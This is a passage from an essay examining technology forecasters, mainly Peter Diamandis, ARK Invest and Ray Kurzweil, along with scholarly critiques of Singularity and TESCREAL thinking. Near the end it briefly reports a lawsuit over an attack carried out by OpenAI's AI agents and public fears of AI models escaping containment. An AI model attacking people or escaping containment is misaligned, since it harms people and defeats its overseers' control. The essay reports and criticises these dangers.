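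A winner would be impressive but wouldn't necessarily have extended anyone's life. Aubrey de Grey, who suggested the prize in 2007, told Friend that the tests probably cover too few of the processes that kill people.

The prize also overlaps with Diamandis's investments. One competitor, Immunis, makes an injection from substances that stem cells release. Diamandis's biotech fund invested in Immunis, and he presented it to customers on one of his trips. The company's head, Hans Keirstead, is a Fountain Life client, and Fountain Life was preparing to test the injection on 200 patients, including Diamandis.

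Justice said that XPRIZE "had to legally remove Peter" from the judging. Diamandis also donated five years of his $250,000 annual salary as chairman to the prize. "I'm a walking conflict of interest, but I announce them!" he told Friend, adding that whether the ideas succeed matters much more than who makes a little money.

### The gathering of January 2021

Eileen Guo investigated Abundance360's worst failure, which was unrelated to forecasting, for MIT Technology Review. The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2021) reprints her article with her comments.

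In December 2020, as COVID-19 filled intensive-care units, California banned private gatherings in the region that includes Los Angeles. Singularity University had already postponed its own executive course, and its head of content had warned Diamandis that inviting people to a city in lockdown "seems like a PR crisis waiting to happen".

The summit went ahead indoors, in XPRIZE's offices, from 24 to 26 January. At least 84 people attended, including staff, speakers and 30 to 33 patrons whose memberships cost $30,000 a year. Everyone took a daily test, but few people wore masks and the organisers didn't ask anyone to quarantine beforehand. Tests can miss an infection for several days, so the negative results during the meeting gave little protection. The first positive result came on 28 January.

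Diamandis published an apology called "A false sense of security" on 12 February, just before Guo was due to interview him. He wrote that he was "humbled and pained", described the precautions and said that 24 people had caught the virus, including himself. The groups he listed add up to only 21 people, a quarter of those present. Guo had heard of 32 cases, and Diamandis told her that number was probably too low if it included relatives.

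In his post, he didn't mention the ban and called the event a "virtual studio-broadcast production" with a live audience, but nobody had applied for a filming permit. He admitted to Guo that his organisation hadn't reported the cases to the health authorities, although state law required it. He said "I screwed up here" and suggested that illness among the staff might explain the failure.

Becker's Hospital Review, summarising a second article by Guo, says that organisers invited attendees to an online session four days after the event. Matt Cook, an anaesthesiologist, recommended treatments that included inhaling amniotic fluid and colloidal silver, and attendees received order forms. American regulators had classed seven of the treatments as fraudulent for COVID-19. The Daily Beast's *Biotech Executive Apologizes for Superspreader Conference by Promoting His Unapproved Products*, citing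 Bloomberg, reports that the session also promoted peptide injections sold by Fountain Life, and that a business partner of the clinic spoke of "good prices".

Diamandis had named both Cook and Fountain Life as advisers on whether the summit could safely go ahead, and they then offered treatments to those who fell ill.

### A newsletter that launches a fund

Diamandis's newsletter of 15 October 2026, *The Age of Programmable Biology*, goes from a forecast to a fund. He starts with the falling cost of sequencing, then adds AI that models the effects of a genetic change and editing tools that make dozens of changes at once. He writes that if you "stack those curves", people can design living products on a computer and then make them.

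He cites Colossal Biosciences, a company that wants to bring back the woolly mammoth, as proof. It has made mice with woolly coats and three animals it calls dire wolves, and has hatched chicks from an artificial egg. He says its technology could lead to drought-resistant crops and enzymes that break down microplastics, among other things. Then he introduces NeoGenesis Capital, a fund manager he founded with Yianni Psaltis to invest in Colossal and its spinoffs. He advises executives to put synthetic biology in their five-year plans now.

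Colossal's dire wolves are healthy animals with 20 planned edits in 14 genes. Producing them was a real achievement, but it falls far short of "designing" life. The company puts the genomes of grey wolves and dire wolves at about 99.5% identical, which leaves roughly 12 million differences in a genome of 2.4 billion letters. Its chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, told New Scientist in 2025 that the animals were grey wolves with 20 edits.

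The forecast also gives only weak support to the fund's strategy. If many technologies are converging on biology, a sensible investor might buy shares in many biotechnology companies, since it's hard to know which will profit. NeoGenesis instead bets on a single company's platform. Diamandis calls this "the same instinct behind XPRIZE", but a prize lets hundreds of teams compete and pays only the winner. More than 600 teams signed up for the longevity prize.

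Diamandis says early in the newsletter that he was among Colossal's first investors, in 2021. A note at the end discloses that he also has a financial interest in NeoGenesis. It adds that Colossal has no stake in NeoGenesis and that the fund has completed its first round of fundraising and isn't publicly seeking investors. Many newsletters disclose less, but his earlier shares still gain value if NeoGenesis raises money for Colossal at a higher price.

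Prices like these can rest on very little trading. Dina (2026), in *Astromech raised $20mn at a $3.8bn valuation*, reports on a company that Colossal spun out. At that valuation, $20 million buys about half of one percent of Astromech, so a small purchase set the price of the whole company. (The valuation also happens to match the 3.8 billion years of evolution that its AI learns from.)

Bold Capital, an older venture firm in which Diamandis is a partner, has about $600 million invested. Friend reports that its holdings in Colossal and two other companies have gained more than fifteenfold on paper. Diamandis's partners sometimes restrain him. One told Friend that the investors were "very happy that we don't do all of Peter's deals", and another said he would never advise anyone to put more than 2–3% of their wealth into longevity.

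The newsletter doesn't include NeoGenesis's fees, but venture funds often charge 2% a year and a fifth of any profit. Suppose outside investors put in $98 million and the managers $2 million. Over ten years the 2% fee would total $20 million, leaving $80 million to invest.

| Final value of the investments | Fees | Managers' share of profit | Managers' own $2 million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 million | $0 | $0 |
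| $80 million | $20 million | $0 | $1.6 million |
| $240 million | $20 million | $28 million | $4.2 million |

In the first row, the outside investors lose $98 million, while the managers lose $2 million and collect $20 million in fees, some of which pays for staff and offices. The managers have a strong reason to want the investments to succeed but a much weaker reason to avoid bad ones.

### Consulting on exponential organisations

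Salim Ismail turned *Exponential Organizations* into a business that runs ten-week programmes for companies and trains consultants in its method. Clients pay for advice on how to grow without adding staff at the same rate, for example by using outside workers, online communities and algorithms.

In the second edition of the book, written in 2023, Ismail, Diamandis and Michael Malone claim that from 2014 to 2021 the ten large American companies that best fitted the model gave shareholders 40 times the return of the ten that fitted it worst. But a ratio of returns can be huge when the lower return is close to zero. A return of 200% is 40 times a return of 5%, but only 10 times one of 20%. Companies that fit the model also tend to be technology companies, whose shares did extremely well in those years whatever their management style.

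Nobody outside the business seems to have compared companies that adopted the method with similar ones that didn't, which is the test clients need. The examples in the first edition have a mixed record. Airbnb and Tesla became enormous. Quirky, which the book praised for developing products about ten times as fast as usual, filed for bankruptcy the year after it was published, and the car maker Local Motors closed in 2022.

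### ARK's forecasts and returns

ARK Invest is easier to check because its funds have a public price every day. Cathie Wood founded the company in 2014 to invest in what she calls disruptive innovation. It argues that AI, robotics, energy storage, blockchain and gene sequencing are converging, and it uses Wright's law to forecast how fast costs will fall. It also publishes forecasts with dates:

| ARK's forecast | Made in | Outcome |
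|---|---|---|
| Tesla's shares reach $4,000 within five years ($267 after later share splits) | 2018 | Reached in January 2021, two years early |
| The world buys 40 million electric cars in 2025 | 2021 | About 21 million, even counting plug-in hybrids |
| Tesla sells 5–10 million cars in 2025 | 2021 | 1.6 million |
| Tesla's shares reach $3,000 in 2025 ($1,000 after a later split) | 2021 | About $450 at the end of 2025 |
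| ARK's strategies return 30–40% a year for five years | December 2021 | Its main fund had lost 21% in total by mid-November 2026 |

ARK's first forecast was bold and correct. For its later share price forecast, ARK also published a range and gave a 25% chance that the split-adjusted price would be $500 or less. The outcome was disappointing, but ARK had not ruled it out. Kurzweil rarely gives readers a range and a probability with his forecasts.

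Wright's law doesn't predict sales, so ARK's forecast for electric cars also needed an assumption about demand. Demand grew about half as much as ARK expected.

The last forecast implied that $10,000 would become $37,000 to $54,000 by December 2026. By 13 November it was worth about $7,900. The same sum in an S&P 500 index fund was worth about $17,300 by August.

ARK's main fund, the ARK Innovation ETF, has done better than this over its whole life. Total Real Returns compares it with the same index fund up to 12 August 2026, with dividends reinvested:

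| Period | ARK Innovation | S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|
| Since launch in October 2014 | +337% | +366% |
| Ten years | +312% | +315% |
| Five years | −33% | +86% |
| Three years | +90% | +80% |
| One year | +6% | +22% |
| Worst fall from a peak | −81% | −34% |

Over nearly twelve years, the fund's investors took far more risk for a slightly lower return. Short periods can make either fund look good. ARK's fund gained 10.4% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 2.3% for the index, according to Buyside Digest's *Hedge Fund Database* (2026). But by 13 November it was down 2.5% for the year and 51% below its February 2021 peak, according to Total Real Returns.

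Most of the fund's investors probably did worse than its long-term record, because they bought in late. The fund charges 0.75% of its assets a year. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's fees rose from $18 million in the year to July 2020 to $132.8 million in the following year. That implies average assets of $2.4 billion in the first year and $17.7 billion in the second, so the fund held much more money near its peak than during most of its rise.

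Fees explain little of the losses. Fortune calculated that charging as little as a large Nasdaq index fund would have added only two percentage points over four years. In early 2022, Wood attributed the losses to the market turning against innovation. Greengold (2022), writing for the research firm Morningstar, replied in *ARKK's Claims of an Anti-Innovation Market Ring Hollow* that the fund had lost 44.3% in a year when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index gained 14.3%.

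A correct forecast about technology wouldn't have been enough either. ARK had promoted AI for years, but its main fund sold its last Nvidia shares in January 2023, shortly before demand for AI chips made Nvidia one of the most valuable companies in the world.

### Who loses when a forecast fails

| Business | Who pays | What happens if the forecast fails |
|---|---|---|
| Books, speeches, summits and consulting | Readers, members and clients, mostly in advance | The seller keeps the money but may find it harder to sell more |
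| Longevity clinics | Patients, every year | The clinic keeps past fees; patients can leave |
| XPRIZE | Donors and sponsors | The foundation doesn't award the main prize |
| ARK's main fund | Investors, as a percentage of the fund's value | ARK's income falls with the fund, but it keeps past fees |
| Venture funds | Investors, through fees and a share of profits | Managers lose their own investment and any share of profits, but keep the fees |

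Only the funds lose money directly and fairly quickly. A summit can replace a forecast that failed with a new one.

A financial stake is some evidence of sincerity, since people without one can make careless predictions for years without losing money. Diamandis bought into Colossal when it was new and has tried many of the treatments he promotes, including five plasma exchanges at $10,000 each. But sincere people can still be selective in what they emphasise. Friend calls Diamandis a "generous grader" of other people's claims. When the AI executive Dario Amodei speculated that AI might double the human lifespan in five to ten years, Diamandis began repeating this as confirmation, although Amodei isn't a medical expert and had added caveats.

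Forecasters with a financial stake also don't always lose money when they are wrong. An early investor can profit as soon as other people believe the forecast, by selling to them years before anyone knows whether it was right. Kurzweil can't profit this way from his bet with Kapor, because the payout depends only on whether a machine passes the test.

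## How scholars and critics read the message

Belief in a forecast can reward early investors, and it can also determine which research gets money, what people worry about and which choices they think they still have. Scholars and critics have studied these effects in terms of recruitment, religion, inevitability and politics.

### Recruiting with a forecast

Someone who wants to build a new technology has nothing to show at first, so they describe the future instead. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) argues that this is a practical part of innovation, because shared expectations attract investors, regulators and customers, give each a role, and gradually commit them to one another.

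Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, points out that these scholars use "promise" to mean potential, whereas an ordinary promise obliges somebody to do something. Technology forecasts often blur the two meanings. Kurzweil's claim that medicine will largely overcome ageing in the 2030s sounds like a commitment, but nobody has agreed to make it happen.

Moore's law, which chip makers treated as a target, is the usual example of a forecast that helped to fulfil itself. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, warn against concluding that any forecast comes true if enough people believe it. They draw on categories that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed for financial models, which fit technology forecasts fairly well:

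| Effect of a forecast | Likely example |
|---|---|
| Hardly any | Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy above 100 by 2019 |
| People act differently | Diamandis's forecasts about biology, if investors fund Colossal because of them |
| The forecast becomes more accurate | Moore's law as an industry target |
| The forecast becomes less accurate | Forecasts of mass job losses from AI, if they turn voters against data centres |

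The same tactic has a drawback. Technologies can take decades to arrive, and Joly and Le Renard (2021) explain that supporters who have to keep many audiences interested may oversell the technology, which produces cycles of hype and disappointment. Borup and colleagues suggest that people who make such claims may later have to answer for them. Pollock and Williams doubt that this applies to distant forecasts with many scientific uncertainties. Kurzweil is much less likely to have to answer for his 2045 forecast than ARK was for its 2025 forecasts.

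The historian Patrick McCray uses the word "visioneers" for people who develop a broad vision of how technology could change the future, do research and engineering to advance it, and promote it to the public and policymakers, according to a definition quoted in The Space Review. His book *The Visioneers* (2012) is about Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who designed space colonies, and Eric Drexler, who proposed manufacturing things atom by atom. According to a Times Higher Education article on the book, both men thought their plans refuted *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that warned of economic collapse on a finite planet.

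McCray's visioneers spread their ideas much more easily than they raised money. A lecture summary in *Skeptic* describes how they struggled to pay for their work and escape the label "pseudoscience", while the writers of *Star Trek* borrowed from them. The large nanotechnology programme that the United States set up in 2000 spent most of its money on chemistry, materials and electronics, not on Drexler's molecular machines. A vision can therefore attract money to a field without bringing much to the person who promoted it. McCray still told UC Santa Barbara that visioneers are important for the health of the technological "ecosystem", and described Elon Musk as O'Neill's progeny "in some ways".

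Kurzweil's forecasts reached policymakers too. He testified at a House Science Committee hearing on nanotechnology in April 2003. The nanotechnology law that Congress passed later that year required officials to consider the technology's possible use in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The timing doesn't prove that his testimony was the reason, but Congress was clearly aware of the subject, as were the officials behind the American and European convergence reports.

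### Apocalypse without God

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) compares popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Geraci, a scholar of religion, finds the same three elements in both: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and new bodies for the people who will live there. The ancient writers also believed God had settled the outcome in advance, and Kurzweil's confidence in his law of accelerating returns resembles that belief.

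| Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Good people suffer in a world full of evil | People are stuck with slow brains and mortal bodies |
| God will soon establish a perfect kingdom | Machine intelligence will soon spread through the cosmos |
| The saved receive glorified bodies | People copy their minds into machines |
| God has decided the outcome | The laws of evolution and technology lead there |

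Kurzweil's forecast only partly fits the parallel with religion. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, stories about AI, like many religious ones, put a period of upheaval before paradise, but Kurzweil mostly describes steady improvement, with no final battle or day of judgement. Some religious scholars also reject the new version of heaven. Geraci and Robinson cite Noreen Herzfeld, who found that its advocates were at odds with most Christian promises of transcendence, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who criticises it from a Jewish perspective.

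In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci argues that these ideas have influenced wider culture. He writes that he is not trying to judge whether they are true.

Science journalist John Horgan calls the Singularity movement a "cult" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. He argues that its followers' intelligence proves nothing, since he also knows intelligent Catholics and Buddhists. This argument is a good answer to anyone who relies on famous supporters.

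But a forecast can resemble religious belief and still be correct. People once prayed to be spared from smallpox, and vaccination later ended the disease. Kurzweil also denies that he was looking for a replacement for faith. He says he began studying trends to time his own inventions.

Horgan's scientific objection is better. Kurzweil argued that a compact genome means a manageable brain design. Horgan replied that neuroscience and genetics kept finding deeper complexity, and that medicine had gained little from the human genome ten years after its first draft. His doubts about imminent immortality have held up well, but his objection was much less informative about AI, because engineers made AI capable without first understanding the brain.

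If hope of personal salvation drives these forecasts, as the religious reading holds, people should tend to put the Singularity just before they expect to die. Kevin Kelly proposed this pattern in 2007, and Kurzweil, who would be 97 in 2045, roughly fits it. But when Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), they found little sign of it. People of all ages tended to say that AI was about 15 to 25 years away.

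### "Will" instead of "may"

Kurzweil's critics also object to his certainty. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, a review of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, says that his language of inevitability turns progress into a "secular eschatology", a doctrine of last things without God. Her best example is a dialogue in which Kurzweil answers an imaginary sceptic called Cassandra. She asks whether he expects a neural network to exceed all human capabilities by 2029, and he replies "Correct." Sarosiek thinks Cassandra is there so that Kurzweil can dismiss her doubts. (In the Greek myth, Cassandra was right.)

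Sarosiek praises the book's imagination but finds its treatment of ethics shallow. She writes that Kurzweil treats moral problems as engineering problems and doesn't say enough about who will control the technology. Only rich people may be able to afford enhanced minds, and a government with access to neural data could monitor or change what people think. These gaps are serious because Kurzweil expects brains to connect to computers in the 2030s.

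Her other objections are more mixed. She criticises Kurzweil's comparison of a mind to a picture file that stays the same on any disk, because it assumes that a body contributes nothing essential to experience. She also argues that death gives life meaning, but many people would disagree, and very few refuse a cure for that reason. Her claim that language models lack common sense looks weak after their progress in 2026.

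In *Googling the Future*, Horner notices the same certainty in *The Singularity Is Near*, where Kurzweil writes that machines and people "will", rather than "may", become indistinguishable. Horner compares him with Karl Marx and Herbert Spencer, who also thought history followed laws, and argues that this kind of writing devalues people's ability to choose their future. Drawing on the historian David Edgerton, Horner would rather study the technologies people actually use.

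Technologies do depend on choices. In 1971, for example, the US Congress stopped funding the development of a supersonic airliner. But Horner goes too far when he calls technological forecasting "essentially fraudulent". Farmer and Lafond give error ranges for their forecasts and tested those ranges against decades of data, and people can use the forecasts without believing in historical destiny.

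The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who set out the European experts' conclusions on convergence, explains how a possibility can turn into a certainty within one sentence. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, calls this "foreshortening the conditional", and one of his examples concerns ageing:

1. If we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder.
2. Therefore, anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder.

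The first statement is reasonable, but the second leaves out the "if", so people start arguing about the ethics of a treatment before asking whether anyone can make it. Nordmann contrasts this with a warning that the Netherlands will be under water if global warming continues, which does lead people to ask whether the trend will continue and whether they can stop it. He thinks charts that extend Moore's law to all technology make the mistake easier to make, and says the charts have no standing among academic historians of technology.

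Nordmann's main practical worry is that people have limited attention for ethics and shouldn't devote it to incredible futures while real technologies need scrutiny. One reply, from cost-benefit analysis, is that a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $100 billion, which would justify a lot of preparation. This argument is much weaker when the 1% is a guess rather than an estimate someone can justify.

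Of his examples, molecular manufacturing and indefinite life still look remote, but the question of how criminal law should treat machines that act for themselves is no longer far-fetched. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents, the Los Angeles Times reported, though the suit is against the company, not the agents.

The language of inevitability is still common in AI. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable", but he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8*, rejects the claim that powerful AI is inevitable and proposes ways to prevent anyone from building artificial general intelligence. Both have a point, since one company can't stop its competitors by giving up, but governments and companies acting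 together might be able to stop them all.

In The Maybe's podcast interview *Beware the AI Prophets*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz describes such predictions as commands disguised as descriptions. If an executive says AI will do people's jobs next year and enough employers reorganise their companies in response, the prediction may come true because they believed it. This explains job forecasts better than medical ones, since nobody can make a treatment work by deciding that it will.

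### Eugenics, utopia and the TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make the broadest political criticism. Their paper *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) argues that the race to build human-level AI grew out of seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym:

- transhumanism, which aims to enhance people with technology;
- Extropianism, an optimistic and often libertarian version of it from the late 1980s and 1990s;
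- singularitarianism, the movement around the Singularity;
- cosmism, which looks forward to intelligence spreading through space;
- Rationalism, a community devoted to better reasoning that formed around Yudkowsky's writing;
- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources;
- longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the distant future.

Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that promises of utopia help companies excuse present harms, such as badly paid data work. They also argue that developers should build systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

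The engineering argument doesn't depend on the history. The history can mislead, as can the comparison with religion, because an idea's origins don't determine what its present supporters want. Critics of the thesis also think the acronym groups together people who oppose one another. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), answered an earlier version of the thesis by pointing to left-wing transhumanists. The writer Ozy Brennan objected in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024) that the movements disagree on important questions.

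Gebru and Torres are right that many of these people know each other and believe AI will transform the world. But there is an important difference between those who want to build it as fast as possible and those who want to ban it.

The science journalist Adam Becker focuses on wealth and power. *More Everything Forever* (2025) argues that dreams of superintelligence, immortality and space colonies reduce political problems to technical ones and let technology billionaires present their companies' growth as a moral duty. Becker thinks most of these futures are unrealistic, and the title of a podcast interview with him calls human-level AI "scientifically impossible". That claim is much riskier now than when his book came out. His political argument could hold even if he is wrong about AI, because a company that builds human-level AI will have even more power.

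Two recent critics apply a similar argument to warnings about AI. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives get rich. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity a story that the industry has imposed. They are right that calling a product frightening can also make it sound impressive. But a warning can suit a company and still be true, and many of the people giving it have nothing to sell.

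### Bill Joy's warning

Warnings about the promoters' forecasts date back to at least 2000. That April, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. He had met Kurzweil in 1998 and taken his forecasts seriously enough to be alarmed by them.

Joy was most worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ can spread. Small groups might also be able to misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, whereas building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large programme. Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up some kinds of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He reported that Kurzweil put humanity's chances of survival at better than even.

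Kurzweil agreed about the dangers but rejected a broad ban. He argued that dangerous technologies develop through thousands of small steps, most of them useful, so a ban would have to cover nearly everything. He thought enforcing it would require a totalitarian state, and that the work would continue in secret among less responsible people. He accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that can replicate in the wild, and wanted much more spending on defences modelled on antivirus software.

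The comparison is only partly reassuring, since people can restore a computer from a backup but can't bring back someone who has died. Covid-19 was a fair test of fast defences. Scientists designed vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genome, but the first large vaccination programmes in Western countries began in December 2020, after well over a million people had died.

Joy and Kurzweil agreed more than their exchange suggests. In October 2005 they co-wrote an article for the New York Times, *Recipe for Destruction*, criticising the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. They also called for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological threats.

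### The Singularity Summit

Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit in 2006, and Yudkowsky's institute ran it every year until 2012. The programme for the first meeting, at Stanford University, included Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who opposed redesigning people. In 2008, Diamandis spoke and Horgan debated Kurzweil. Horgan later described the event as a "revival meeting for the faithful", though the organisers had invited him to disagree.

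The Summit is good evidence for the sociologists' view of forecasts. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company DeepMind, spoke there in 2010. They met Thiel around then, and he became one of their first investors. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, later developed AlphaFold.

It also shows how people who shared a premise could reach opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky now argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone, the thesis of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spoke at several Summits, calls that thesis "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), where he also attacks Amodei's September appeal to AI companies to slow down.

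### Andreessen's enemies

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went much further than Kurzweil in dismissing danger. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) describes a decades-long campaign against technology under names that include "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management". It quotes the law of accelerating returns and lists Kurzweil among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, along with William Nordhaus, who concluded that no Singularity was likely before 2100.

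Andreessen also writes that slowing down AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Nordmann had criticised almost exactly this argument sixteen years earlier. Andreessen doesn't show which deaths a particular delay would cause, or account for any it might prevent.

Not all technological optimists share the position taken in the manifesto. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered it a month later in *My techno-optimism*. He wanted faster progress in defensive technologies, such as vaccines and computer security, and more caution about superintelligent AI. His view is much closer to Kurzweil's reply to Joy than Andreessen's is.

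### Diamandis on trust and fear

Diamandis changed his message in 2026. In April he told the podcaster James Altucher that the next pandemic would be one of fear, which he blamed on uncertainty about jobs and on Hollywood. According to *Peter Diamandis Warns of the Emotional Pandemic* (Altucher, 2026), Diamandis had launched a Future Vision XPRIZE to pay for hopeful stories.

By August he was blaming the technology industry as well. In *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem*, Diamandis (2026) wrote that "the public is not wrong", and that 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. He attributed the loss of trust to warnings of mass job losses, AI models escaping containment, companies that don't let outsiders inspect their systems, and executives getting richer while wages barely move. He also quoted Amodei's admission that AI companies haven't delivered on their big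 promises.

There is good evidence for the backlash. Political Wire (2026) reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* that voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure in November. Diamandis's explanation has less support. He wrote that the anger was economic and that "nobody cares about alignment", the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Opponents do complain about electricity bills, but a survey about data centres can't show that people don't care about AI safety.

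He also mainly blamed the companies for frightening people about jobs, although he had forecast job cuts and unemployment himself on Altucher's podcast. If such forecasts lead voters to block data centres, they also slow the technology's development.

His answer in August was to prove abundance is real through much cheaper healthcare, a free tutor for every child and an $80,000 house. He named real advances, including faster analysis of laboratory data and a successful late-stage trial of a melanoma vaccine, but none of these automatically makes treatment cheaper.

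In November he put more weight on danger. Diamandis (2026), in *Alignment, Containment, and Fear*, wrote that the next 18 months would probably shape the century, and that AI companies should put alignment "ahead of everything else". He supported three practical measures:

- AI companies should adopt a common measure of progress and agree on limits they won't pass until they can monitor AI well enough.
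- Competing companies should test each other's models before release.
- Each company should publish the share of its computing power that it spends on alignment every quarter.

The third is easy to check and badly needed. OpenAI pledged 20% in 2023, but in 2024 it dissolved the team responsible for the work. For the first, Diamandis endorsed a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to track how well models predict text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

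Diamandis still thinks fear is a large part of the problem, and he disputes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warnings about losing control. Harari argues that abundance will go to either AI or humanity. Diamandis answers that an AI that wanted more energy would help build fusion reactors, which would make energy cheaper for everyone. That might happen once the reactors exist, but until then AI and households compete for the same electricity, which is one reason people oppose data centres.

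His support for deliberate pacing is also hard to reconcile with the idea that progress follows a law. If a few companies can agree to slow AI down, when it arrives depends partly on what they decide.

In August, Diamandis asked his followers on X how technology companies could regain trust. The most popular reply was that the companies should deliver better health, housing and education, "Not messaging. Not PR. Not safety pledges." He called it the best answer he received.
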